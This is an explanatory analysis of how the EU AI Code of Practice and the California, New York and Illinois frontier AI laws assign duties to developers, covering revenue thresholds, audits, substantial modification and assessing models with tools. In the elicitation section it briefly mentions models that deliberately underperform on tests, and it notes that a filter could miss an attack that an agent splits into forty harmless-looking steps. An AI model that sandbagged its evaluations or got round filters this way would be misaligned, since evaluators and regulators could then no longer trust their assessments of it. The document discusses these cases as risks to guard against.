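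A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A developer with $40 million in revenue is therefore large if it belongs to a retailer with $20 billion in revenue, even if none of the retailer's revenue comes from AI. An investor's revenue does not count if the investor has no control over the developer. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes large in January 2028.

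### Duties on the company and duties on each model

Both the Code and the state laws divide the work between standing duties on the company and duties that recur with each model.

| | EU (signatories of the Code) | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Company as a whole | A framework; assigned responsibility for systemic risk; a process for reporting serious incidents | Incident reports from all frontier developers. From large ones: a framework, internal governance and summaries of risk from internal use. New York and Illinois add a disclosure statement, and Illinois a yearly audit |
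| Each model | A Model Report, which may cover several linked models | A transparency report, in which large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments |

The distinction between ordinary and large frontier developers matters most for the transparency report. An ordinary frontier developer has to publish seven items, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of the seven is a risk assessment. Only a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Both kinds of developer may put the information in a longer document, such as the system cards many already publish with a new model.

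Incident reports concern particular models, but the developer needs one reporting channel for all its models. In New York, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving "one or more" of its frontier models within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The states also differ in their protections for staff who raise concerns. Illinois requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Davis Wright Tremaine considers this stronger than California's whistleblower protections and notes that New York's Act has none.

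A privately held developer must name in its New York disclosure statement everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, need only name owners of 50% or more. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, charge them for the cost of running the regime and fine those that fail to file $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate. Illinois also requires developers to register, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

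New York's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. An ordinary frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek the $1 million penalty from it under that clause. California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois audit, which begins in 2028, covers a large frontier developer's compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section contains the duties on the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit does not cover it. A company that first qualifies as large after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

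The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor does not have to test a model, but section 10 requires the developer to comply with its own framework. The audit can therefore cover whatever the developer promises in that framework. If the developer promises to test each model with access to a command line, the auditor should check that the tests took place. A developer that promises only to test the model in a chat window can pass without anyone examining the coding agent.

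During the bill's passage, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The enacted text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. The auditor is entitled to unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

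### Three companies

The first company has annual revenue of $400 million and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the American state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the seven basic items, report critical incidents and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework, and no state law requires it to assess the model. If it offers the model in the EU, it owes the full duties of Article 55, because the training compute is 30 times the European threshold and revenue is irrelevant. If its revenue rose to $510 million, it would owe the heavier American duties from the following January, even if the model had not changed.

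The second company has revenue of $5 billion, but none of its models took more than 9 × 10^25 operations to train. It has no duties under the three state laws, no matter how many such models it has or how widely people use them. In the EU it must assess every model above 10^25. If it trained its largest model for slightly more than 10^25 further operations, it would become both a frontier developer and a large one.

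The third company only builds agents on another company's model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers, whatever their revenue. In the EU the company would normally be a downstream provider, with no duties under Chapter V unless it modified the model substantially or the developer had excluded the EU market. Yet the company decides which tools and permissions the agents have and how many run together. The developer owes the duties for the model but may know little about those choices.

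### From compute spending to revenue in New York

New York's original Act placed its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for training such models. An early draft from the New York State Legislature required large developers to put a written safety and security protocol in place before deploying a frontier model.

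The aggregate test added little to the test for the model, although it appears to measure the company. The model test already had a $100 million threshold, so a company that had trained a frontier model had ordinarily spent enough to qualify. The original Act also covered cheaper models that a company had distilled from a frontier model, and the aggregate test mattered mainly for those.

The 2026 amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Governor Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

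A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell meets a spending test. Under the revenue test, it remains an ordinary frontier developer even if its model is the most capable in the world. An established company that trains its first frontier model cheaply meets the revenue test but might not meet a spending test.

As computing gets cheaper, larger training runs also fall below a fixed spending threshold. At the speed the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. The run would cost $112 million at $2 an hour, but at $1.50 the same model would cost $84 million to train and fall below New York's old threshold.

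Spending is also easier to dispute than revenue. A developer might leave out failed runs, repeated work or abandoned branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that such exclusions would let developers game the rules by not counting much of their development process. Revenue appears in ordinary accounts, so outsiders can check it more easily, but it is a poor guide to danger because the first company's model is just as capable at $400 million in revenue as at $510 million.

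### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a company's characteristics should trigger frontier AI law, and that the duties should cover the company's risky activities as a whole. It would keep rules about models but place them within a wider regime for the developer.

Their first reason is that training compute has become a poor sign of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If AI systems automate research, a covered model could also discover a more efficient design that its developer uses to train a model below the threshold. Legislators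 would then have to decide whether the new model should also be covered.

They also argue that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could pose a serious risk that a law covering only the stronger model could miss.

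The third reason is that a company is easier to identify over time than a model, since developers constantly retrain, combine and repackage their networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company should regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models or systems. Between those disclosures, it would also report major decisions, whether it called them new model releases or changes to old models. They compare this to banking and insurance, where American law often regulates the firm because its products change quickly.

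Their sample trigger would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities comparable to or beyond human cognition, would count. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based only on compute spending.

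Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. The first is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms at the frontier. This answers the worry about corporate restructuring well, and the affiliate rule in the state laws works in much the same way. It is less convincing on accounting, because a company could remain a single legal entity and still dispute which expenses count as covered research.

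They find the second objection more worrying. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a law for the biggest spenders would miss many of the companies building dangerous models. They reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the other companies. Society might have to rely partly on making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack.

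The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. This definition could cover a cheap model from a small firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that triggers of this kind would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding them would make the law apply. Government testing could reduce that problem, but much of the evidence would still come from the developers.

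Regulating the company also leaves some problems of definition, because someone must still decide when a decision is "major" or a capability is new. But the proposal does move the difficult judgement to a point where a mistake does less harm. A mistake there might delay one disclosure, whereas a mistake about the trigger could exempt a company altogether.

### How far the state laws regulate companies

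The state laws come close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step, in which a model triggers the law but the duties extend to the developer's wider activities. Published frameworks, governance rules and regular summaries of internal risk all fit that description. Illinois' audit goes furthest, because the auditor must judge the company's controls.

The company-level duties still depend on the definition of a frontier model. A framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, and catastrophic risk means risk from a frontier model. In the two-model example, the weaker model would probably fall outside the framework unless the developer chose to include it. The required cybersecurity section covers model weights and does not mention algorithmic secrets. The transparency report also depends on whether a model is new or substantially modified, the question Ball and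 Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

The federal FRONTIER Act would move further towards their proposal. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a "large" tier for frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The first company, with revenue of $400 million, would join that tier if it had spent enough, and would then need a framework and a yearly audit. A licensed outside body would continually assess whether companies in a "very large" tier, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, were keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill keeps 10^26 operations as the entry condition, so it would not cover the second company.

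Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger could cover the second company if it spent enough on research, but probably not the third, which develops no models. They expect frontier developers to build and control most of the widely used systems themselves. If independent firms build many of them instead, a law that regulates only the developer will not cover those firms.

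## When an update counts as a new model

Developers keep changing their models after release. They do more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, connect new tools and let the models run longer on each request. If a duty applies once per model, the developer has to know whether a changed model still counts as the same one.

In the EU, almost nothing a provider does to its own model legally makes it a new model, but the provider may still have to assess it again. The US state laws require a transparency report for both new frontier models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, so whether an updated model counts as new matters less than whether the modification is substantial. None of the three statutes defines a substantial modification.

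### One model from pre-training onwards

In paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins when the provider starts the large pre-training run. Any later development of that model by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Small experimental runs before the large one do not start the lifecycle.

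The Commission chose this broad rule because developers build models in overlapping steps. They distil one network into another, merge the weights of several, or use quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources. It would be hard to say which of these steps creates a new model, but a large pre-training run is easier to identify.

The developer in the earlier compute example used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for its main run and 7 × 10^25 for post-training. The post-training took almost twice as much compute but did not create a new model. The provider would keep one set of technical documentation and update it throughout the model's life.

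Some cases remain unclear. If a provider uses the weights of a two-year-old model as the starting point for another huge training run on new data, the run could be further development of the old model or the start of a new lifecycle. Paragraph 23 supports either answer. The Guidelines require the provider to count the compute behind the old weights in the new total, but that does not settle whether there are one or two models.

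It is also unclear whether a distilled model counts as a new model. A small model that a provider trains from scratch to imitate a large one has its own training run, which suggests that it is separate. But the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, and it responds by interpreting "model" broadly. The annex excludes the parent's training compute from the count "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently expects both cases, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish them.

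### What the Code means by "model"

In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, one model may have many versions, which can differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Tools normally belong to the AI system, so a "version" in the Code includes somewhat more than a trained network.

The word "model" has two meanings, depending on what a signatory is doing. When assessing and reducing risk, signatories generally use it to mean all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

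A developer might have a chat version of a model, a coding version with a command line, and an internal version that refuses nothing. The assessment should include the internal version, even though it is not for sale, because it shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights. A version for translating contracts, with a few dozen customers and no unusual abilities, might add nothing to the risk and could be left out.

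When a signatory compares models, "model" means a single version. Otherwise the comparison would have no clear result. For example, if one version of an old model scores 70 on a hacking test and another scores 30, a new model that scores 50 is more capable on that test than the second version but not the first.

### Why the same model may need a new assessment

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must then keep running lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points set out in its framework. It can define these by measures such as time, training compute, inference compute or the number of people with access. It must also monitor the model in use and take account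 of serious incidents.

Measure 7.6 determines when this lighter work is no longer enough. The signatory must update its Model Report, and repeat the full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has occurred that the signatory listed in the report as one that would end the justification.
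- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

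The test is whether the signatory's justification for accepting a risk still holds, however large or small the change. Suppose a signatory accepted the risk of cyberattacks because its model could not break into a test network without human help. Fine-tuning the model on a large collection of poetry would probably leave that reasoning intact, but connecting it to a command line could invalidate the reasoning, even if the work took only an afternoon. An incident at another company could also undermine the justification, even if the signatory had changed nothing.

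If the signatory makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For other triggers, it must do so within a "reasonable" time. It may reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For example, giving a model access to a command line might require new hacking tests but leave the results on biological weapons valid.

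The signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can take up to 15 more business days, but it must promptly send an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes any material changes in the wider risk landscape.

A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among the most capable it has on the market. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. A signatory's less capable models have no six-month deadline, although Measure 7.6 still applies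 to them.

These deadlines do not bind providers that have not signed the Code. But the European Commission considers that Article 55 requires every provider to assess each model continuously, which may involve thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

### The lighter route for similar models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work when a model resembles a "safe reference model", which is one the signatory has good reason to consider safe. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

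A model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the model's scores are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

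Samwald and colleagues allow a signatory to disregard a small gain in capability if it does not materially increase risk. The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

The comparison concerns one systemic risk at a time, so a new version might qualify as similarly safe or safer for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The signatory could then do without independent external evaluators for the biological tests, but would normally still need them for the cyber tests. It may also not have to give outside researchers free access after release for the risk on which the version qualifies. Signatories need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model, but they must still assess it.

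A model keeps this status only while its reference model still qualifies as safe. If a researcher discovered a dangerous ability in the reference model, the signatory might no longer have grounds to call it safe. The signatory would then have six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it had skipped. The discovery may well apply to the second model too, since the two are similar. If it undermines the justification for the second model, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, which could be much sooner than six months.

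### Changes made by another company

The rule that an updated model is still the same model applies only to the provider's own updates. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

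For a model with systemic risk that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would normally remain outside the rule. If the bank used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

If the bank doesn't know the original model's compute figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The smaller modification would exceed that limit. A company can therefore acquire duties because the original developer kept its compute figure private.

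The Commission justifies this rule by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the risk. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the test. Compute is a poor measure of some changes, because removing a model's safeguards may take very little training. The one-third figure is only indicative, though, so the Commission could argue that a modification that used less compute had significantly changed the systemic risk.

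### What "substantially modified" could mean in the US states

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party, so a modified version that stays inside the company does not require one.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. The law's definitions, as AGORA reproduces them, do not include "substantially modified". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) take the same approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the phrase "substantially modified" remained in the enacted Illinois law.

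Smaller frontier developers, which need no framework, must apply an undefined phrase without even a criterion of their own to follow.

On one reading, an update counts as a new model only if it changes the trained network. The definition of a frontier model partly supports this, because it refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Both named examples are kinds of training, which suggests that the "other" modifications are too. New tools, a larger inference budget or weaker filters would then never require a report, however much they changed what the model could do.

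On another reading, the test is whether the change materially affects catastrophic risk. This fits the purpose of the report better, since a large developer must summarise its assessments of that risk. A January summary of a model used through a chat window would give the public little information about the same model with command-line access in June. The broad statutory definition of an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system also supports this reading.

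A modification could also count as substantial if it made one of the report's basic items significantly wrong, such as the supported languages, types of output, intended uses or restrictions. This test would suit smaller developers, whose reports need not contain a risk assessment, but it could produce odd results, such as requiring a new report for a model that gained support for Welsh but not for one that became much better at hacking.

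The reading based on risk makes the most sense of the statute, although the narrower one is probably easier to defend from the wording. The large developers' own frameworks may matter more than either reading. An attorney general could argue that "substantially modified" has an objective meaning and that a developer's criterion is too narrow. But the statutes explicitly call for the developer to decide whether a modification is substantial, so a court might well accept any reasonable method.

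The choice of criterion matters because New York can penalise a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer can change its criterion, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The wording sets no waiting period, so a developer could apparently adopt a looser criterion, release a modified model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

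New York is the most likely to define this phrase officially, because its new office can make rules, while California's yearly review of definitions does not cover the phrase.

It is also unclear when large frontier developers must start publishing transparency reports in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine lists these reports among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028, but the May amendment applies that date only to the framework and the audit. If the enacted text is the same, a large developer could owe Illinois reports during 2027, before the state requires the framework that explains when they are due.

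Legislators could have written a clearer test. A different Illinois bill, published on the General Assembly's website, would require a safety protocol and a transparency report for each release. A release would be exempt if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a frontier model it has already evaluated in a similar way. The developer would still make the judgement, but it would know what to compare and which earlier model to compare against.

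### A year of releases

In this example, a large frontier developer that has signed the Code releases a model in January that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer accepts the risk of cyberattacks because the model, behind a chat window with filters, failed to break into a test network without human help. The table gives the likely treatment of six later changes, assuming that all three state laws are in force and the developer's framework does not settle the question.

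| Change | EU, under the Code | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| March: a point upgrade that improves the model's writing but not its scores on dangerous tasks | Same model. Lighter tests, with no immediate update if the justification still holds | Probably no report |
| May: more reinforcement learning, which doubles the model's success at hacking tasks | Same model. Full assessment and updated Model Report before release | Report very likely due |
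| June: access to a command line and the web | Same model. Full assessment before release, because the tools undermine the January justification | Report due if a change in risk counts, but not if only changes to the network count |
| August: ten times as much inference compute for each request | Same model. Full assessment before release if the extra compute materially improves dangerous abilities | Report due only if a change in risk counts and the increase is material |
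| September: a small distilled model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations | Unclear. If it is a version of the January model, the developer must consider it in the assessment. If it is separate, it is below the threshold for systemic risk | Probably no report, because the model is below 10^26 operations |
| November: the large model under a second name, with fewer filters, for vetted customers | Same model. Full assessment before release unless an earlier one already justified offering this version | Report due if a change in risk counts, but not if only changes to the network count |

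The developer's version numbers have no legal effect in either column. Even if the developer called the March release "2.0" and the May release "1.2", the May release would need more attention. The March changes would still be included in the EU process, because the developer would describe the current versions when it updated its Model Report in May.

The August change is the hardest to notice from outside because it leaves the network unchanged. The Code treats an increase in inference compute as a possible reason for a new assessment. Under the narrow reading of US law, the developer could make that change without telling the public.

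The distilled model could escape both the EU and US rules even if it is as good at hacking as the January model was. In the EU, its provider could argue that it is a separate model below the compute threshold, and it would then be up to the Commission to designate it. In the US, a lawyer might argue that it is still covered as a "substantially modified version" of the large model, since the phrase does not expressly require the modified version to exceed 10^26 operations itself. That argument is weaker in New York, where legislators replaced an Act that expressly covered some distilled models with one that does not mention them.

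### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. This is a real case like the November one.

The Code's glossary includes versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations", so these are two versions of one model. Anthropic's risk assessment should cover both if both contribute to the systemic risk. Because there is only one model, a single Model Report is enough, and it should describe both versions and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. If the same pre-training run also produced the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all four names belong to that model under the Guidelines, but the names alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

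The two names matter more when Anthropic wants to use the lighter route, because each comparison uses only one version. The version with fewer safeguards could hardly qualify as similarly safe to the better-protected one, since the missing safeguards would probably increase the risk. But the better-protected version could use the other as its reference if the less protected version had completed a full assessment and its risks were acceptable.

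Unless the lighter route applies, Samwald and colleagues also require a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This lets the evaluators test both what the model can do and how well the filters work.

The American laws are more open to interpretation. If Anthropic deploys both versions together, one transparency report covering both should be enough. It is less clear whether a developer needs a second report if it deploys the protected version first and the other a month later. Under the narrow reading it would not, because the network has not changed. Under the risk-based reading, it would need one if removing the safeguards materially increased catastrophic risk. The product's name should not matter under either reading.

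### Splitting changes and repeating tests

A rule for updates can fail by letting a developer split a large change into steps that each look minor, or by forcing the developer to repeat expensive tests after changes that do not matter.

Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of tasks on a hacking test in January. Its developer then makes ten releases, each adding four percentage points, and by December the model succeeds at 60%. Suppose also that the framework treats a gain of ten points as substantial. If the developer compares each release with the one before it, it never has to publish a new report. If it compares each release with the last version it reported on, the third, sixth and ninth releases require reports, because each is 12 points above the last reported version.

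The state laws refer only to a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which could mean the previous release or the last one the developer reported on. A careful developer would specify the second in its framework. The problem can arise without bad faith, since frequent small releases are a normal way to improve software.

The Code handles this better because the signatory has to check whether its written justification still holds. If the signatory accepted the risk in its January report on condition that the model succeeded at less than 30% of the tasks, the third release would break that condition by succeeding at 32%, even if the latest step was small. The six-month update provides a further check for the most capable models.

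Under the lighter route, a signatory may disregard minor gains over a reference model, and Appendix 2 does not require that reference to always be the original model. The signatory could compare a third version with the second, and a fourth with the third. Each new reference would need its own full assessment and Model Report, so the signatory would be unlikely to miss a large cumulative gain, but independent evaluators might not examine the model for several versions in a row.

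Testing every change in full would also strain both developers and outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. That is about a month, so a developer with monthly releases would be testing almost without a break. The European Commission acknowledges that the outside evaluation industry is still developing. Evaluators who had to test a new writing style would have less time to test a new hacking ability.

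If someone finds a way around a model's filters, users are safer when the developer closes the gap that day than when it waits a month for a full set of test results. The Code allows an immediate fix in most cases, because a change that only strengthens a safeguard does not undermine the justification for accepting the risk. The developer should still run quick tests, since fine-tuning a model to refuse one kind of request can change its other behaviour.

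Splitting is harder for a regulator to detect than needless testing, which costs the developer money and produces visibly repetitive paperwork. Splitting saves the developer work and may produce no document at all, and the scores that would reveal it are usually in the developer's own records.

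## Assessing the model inside a system under the EU Code

A signatory of the Code may have to repeat its risk assessment when its model gets a new tool, so the assessment has to take some account of the system around the model. The signatory must test the model under conditions like those in which people will use it, but no provision requires it to assess every system that contains the model. Nearly all the detail on this subject is in the Code rather than the Act.

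### The binding text

Article 55(1), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, has two points relevant to integrating a model into a system. Point (a) requires a provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing "of the model". Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Neither point mentions AI systems or tools.

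Point (b) makes it hard to read the whole article as requiring tests of the network alone, though a provider could argue for that from point (a). People can use a model only through some system, even if that system is just a chat window, so any risk from "use" is a risk from the model inside a system. The definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* prints beside the article, supports the same reading. It covers only risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and that chain includes the companies that build products on the model.

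Article 55 therefore probably requires a provider to assess risks that arise in systems, but it doesn't specify how. A provider might run the model with access to a command line, or only reason about what the model would do with that access.

Annex XI of the Act, which lists what providers must document, comes closer to naming the system. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the list for models with systemic risk includes, "where applicable", a detailed description of "the system architecture" explaining how the software components feed into each other. The Annex does not specify whose system this is. The term might cover only the filters and other software that the provider runs around its own model, or it might also include customers' products. In either case, the provider has to describe the architecture but does not have to test it.

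### Recital (b) of the Code

In recital (b), Samwald and colleagues limit the safety chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But they add in the next sentence that signatories should also consider the model's surroundings, where these are "reasonably foreseeable": how the system around the model is put together, which other programs may come to contain it, and how much computing power it has when it runs. These affect what the model does and whether its safeguards work. For example, a filter that blocks a request for a complete cyberattack in a chat window might miss the same attack when an agent divides it into forty ordinary-looking steps.

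The two sentences are compatible because a signatory that gives its model a command line during an evaluation is still testing the model, and the command line is part of the test conditions.

The recital does not itself create a commitment, and its "should" is weaker than the "will" used in the Code's measures. But under recital (i), signatories must interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. If a measure is unclear about whether to take tools into account, both recitals support including them.

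### How firm each commitment is

The table follows the order of an assessment and uses the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code. "Firm" means the commitment does not depend on what the signatory knows or can foresee, though the Code as a whole is voluntary.

| Provision | What the signatory does about integration | Strength |
|---|---|---|
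| Appendix 1.3.3 | Considers tools, autonomy and user numbers as possible sources of risk | Examples only, although Article 55 itself requires providers to assess sources |
| Appendix 3.2, planned uses | Tests the model with software and tools equivalent to those planned or considered for it | Firm |
| Appendix 3.2, similar models | Tests the model with software and tools equivalent to those already used with similar models | Limited to integrations that the signatory knows of, if it cannot exclude a similar use |
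| Measure 7.3 | Explains its assumptions and uncertainties about integration in the Model Report | Firm |
| Measure 3.5, own systems | Monitors the model as part of any AI system that the signatory itself provides or uses | Firm |
| Measure 3.5, other companies' systems | Gathers information through user feedback, logs, public forums and similar means | Examples only, within a firm duty to monitor the model |
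| Measure 10.1 | Keeps a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems | Limited to what the signatory is aware of |

### Sources of risk

Affordances are what a model's setting lets it do. Appendix 1.3.3 lists them with other possible sources of risk. The list includes access to tools (which can include other AI models), computing power or physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the ease of running the model at high volume. Unlike Annex XIII, the appendix expressly includes the number of end-users of any system that contains the model.

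The Code treats the ability to use tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance. For example, a model that could operate a browser but has no access to one has the capability without the affordance.

Signatories use the list mainly to find risks beyond the four that every signatory must analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A signatory must analyse the risk of cyberattacks, for example, even if it plans to give its model no tools. For these four risks, affordances matter more later, when the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and tests the model against them.

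### Matching the tests to the expected use

Appendix 3.2 is the most important provision on integration. It covers elicitation, the work of getting a model to show all its abilities. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks an ability, because the testers gave it poor instructions or no tools, or because it deliberately underperformed. Signatories must minimise the last two possibilities. The appendix suggests techniques such as adjusting the scaffolding, the tools and the computing power the model may use at test time.

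Signatories must also meet two minimum standards. One is to be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. If a criminal group could plausibly write software that lets the model run attack tools, the testers need software at least as good, even if no legitimate customer would want it.

The second standard is to match the "expected use context". The signatory determines this from integrations that are "planned or considered" for the model and from those already in use with similar models. The appendix does not specify whose plans count. The phrase most naturally means the signatory's own plans, but it could also include a plan that a large customer has described to the signatory.

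Under the rule on similar models, what a signatory must test can depend on other companies' products. The glossary defines a similar model as one that, on the information available to the signatory, has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances. If a rival sells a coding agent built on such a model, the signatory must test its own model with equivalent tools unless it can exclude a similar use. Recital (i) gives the AI Office good grounds to reject a signatory's argument that the models have different affordances, and so are not similar, because only the rival's has a command line. That argument is circular, because the comparison is meant to find out which affordances the signatory's model may acquire.

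Appendix 3.1 supports the same conclusion. It requires external validity, which means the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A chat-only test is very unlikely to meet this standard if customers will use the model with a command line.

### Risk tiers defined by the model

After testing, the signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must use risk tiers defined "in terms of model capabilities". The definitions may also include other metrics, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For risks outside the four that every signatory must analyse, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

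A tier doesn't have to describe a system. A framework might define one by what the model can do, such as "can break into a defended company network without human help". Integration still affects whether the model reaches that tier, because the tests in Appendix 3.2 measure its abilities with tools. But the model's tier is the same whether a customer gives it a practice network or the passwords to a power station. The signatory has to account for that difference when it estimates the probability and severity of harm.

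Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. When setting it, signatories must consider that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have underestimated it, and that someone may bypass the safeguards. The margin is therefore the Code's main protection against systems that nobody has built yet.

### Assumptions, monitoring and records

Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must explain in its Model Report how it assumes people will use the model and build it into systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. A signatory does not breach this duty merely because an assumption turns out to be wrong. If a signatory assumes, for example, that no customer will let the model run for more than an hour, the AI Office can challenge the assumption or ask what happens if it is wrong. The public may not see the assumption, since the published summary needs only high-level descriptions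 of the results and safeguards.

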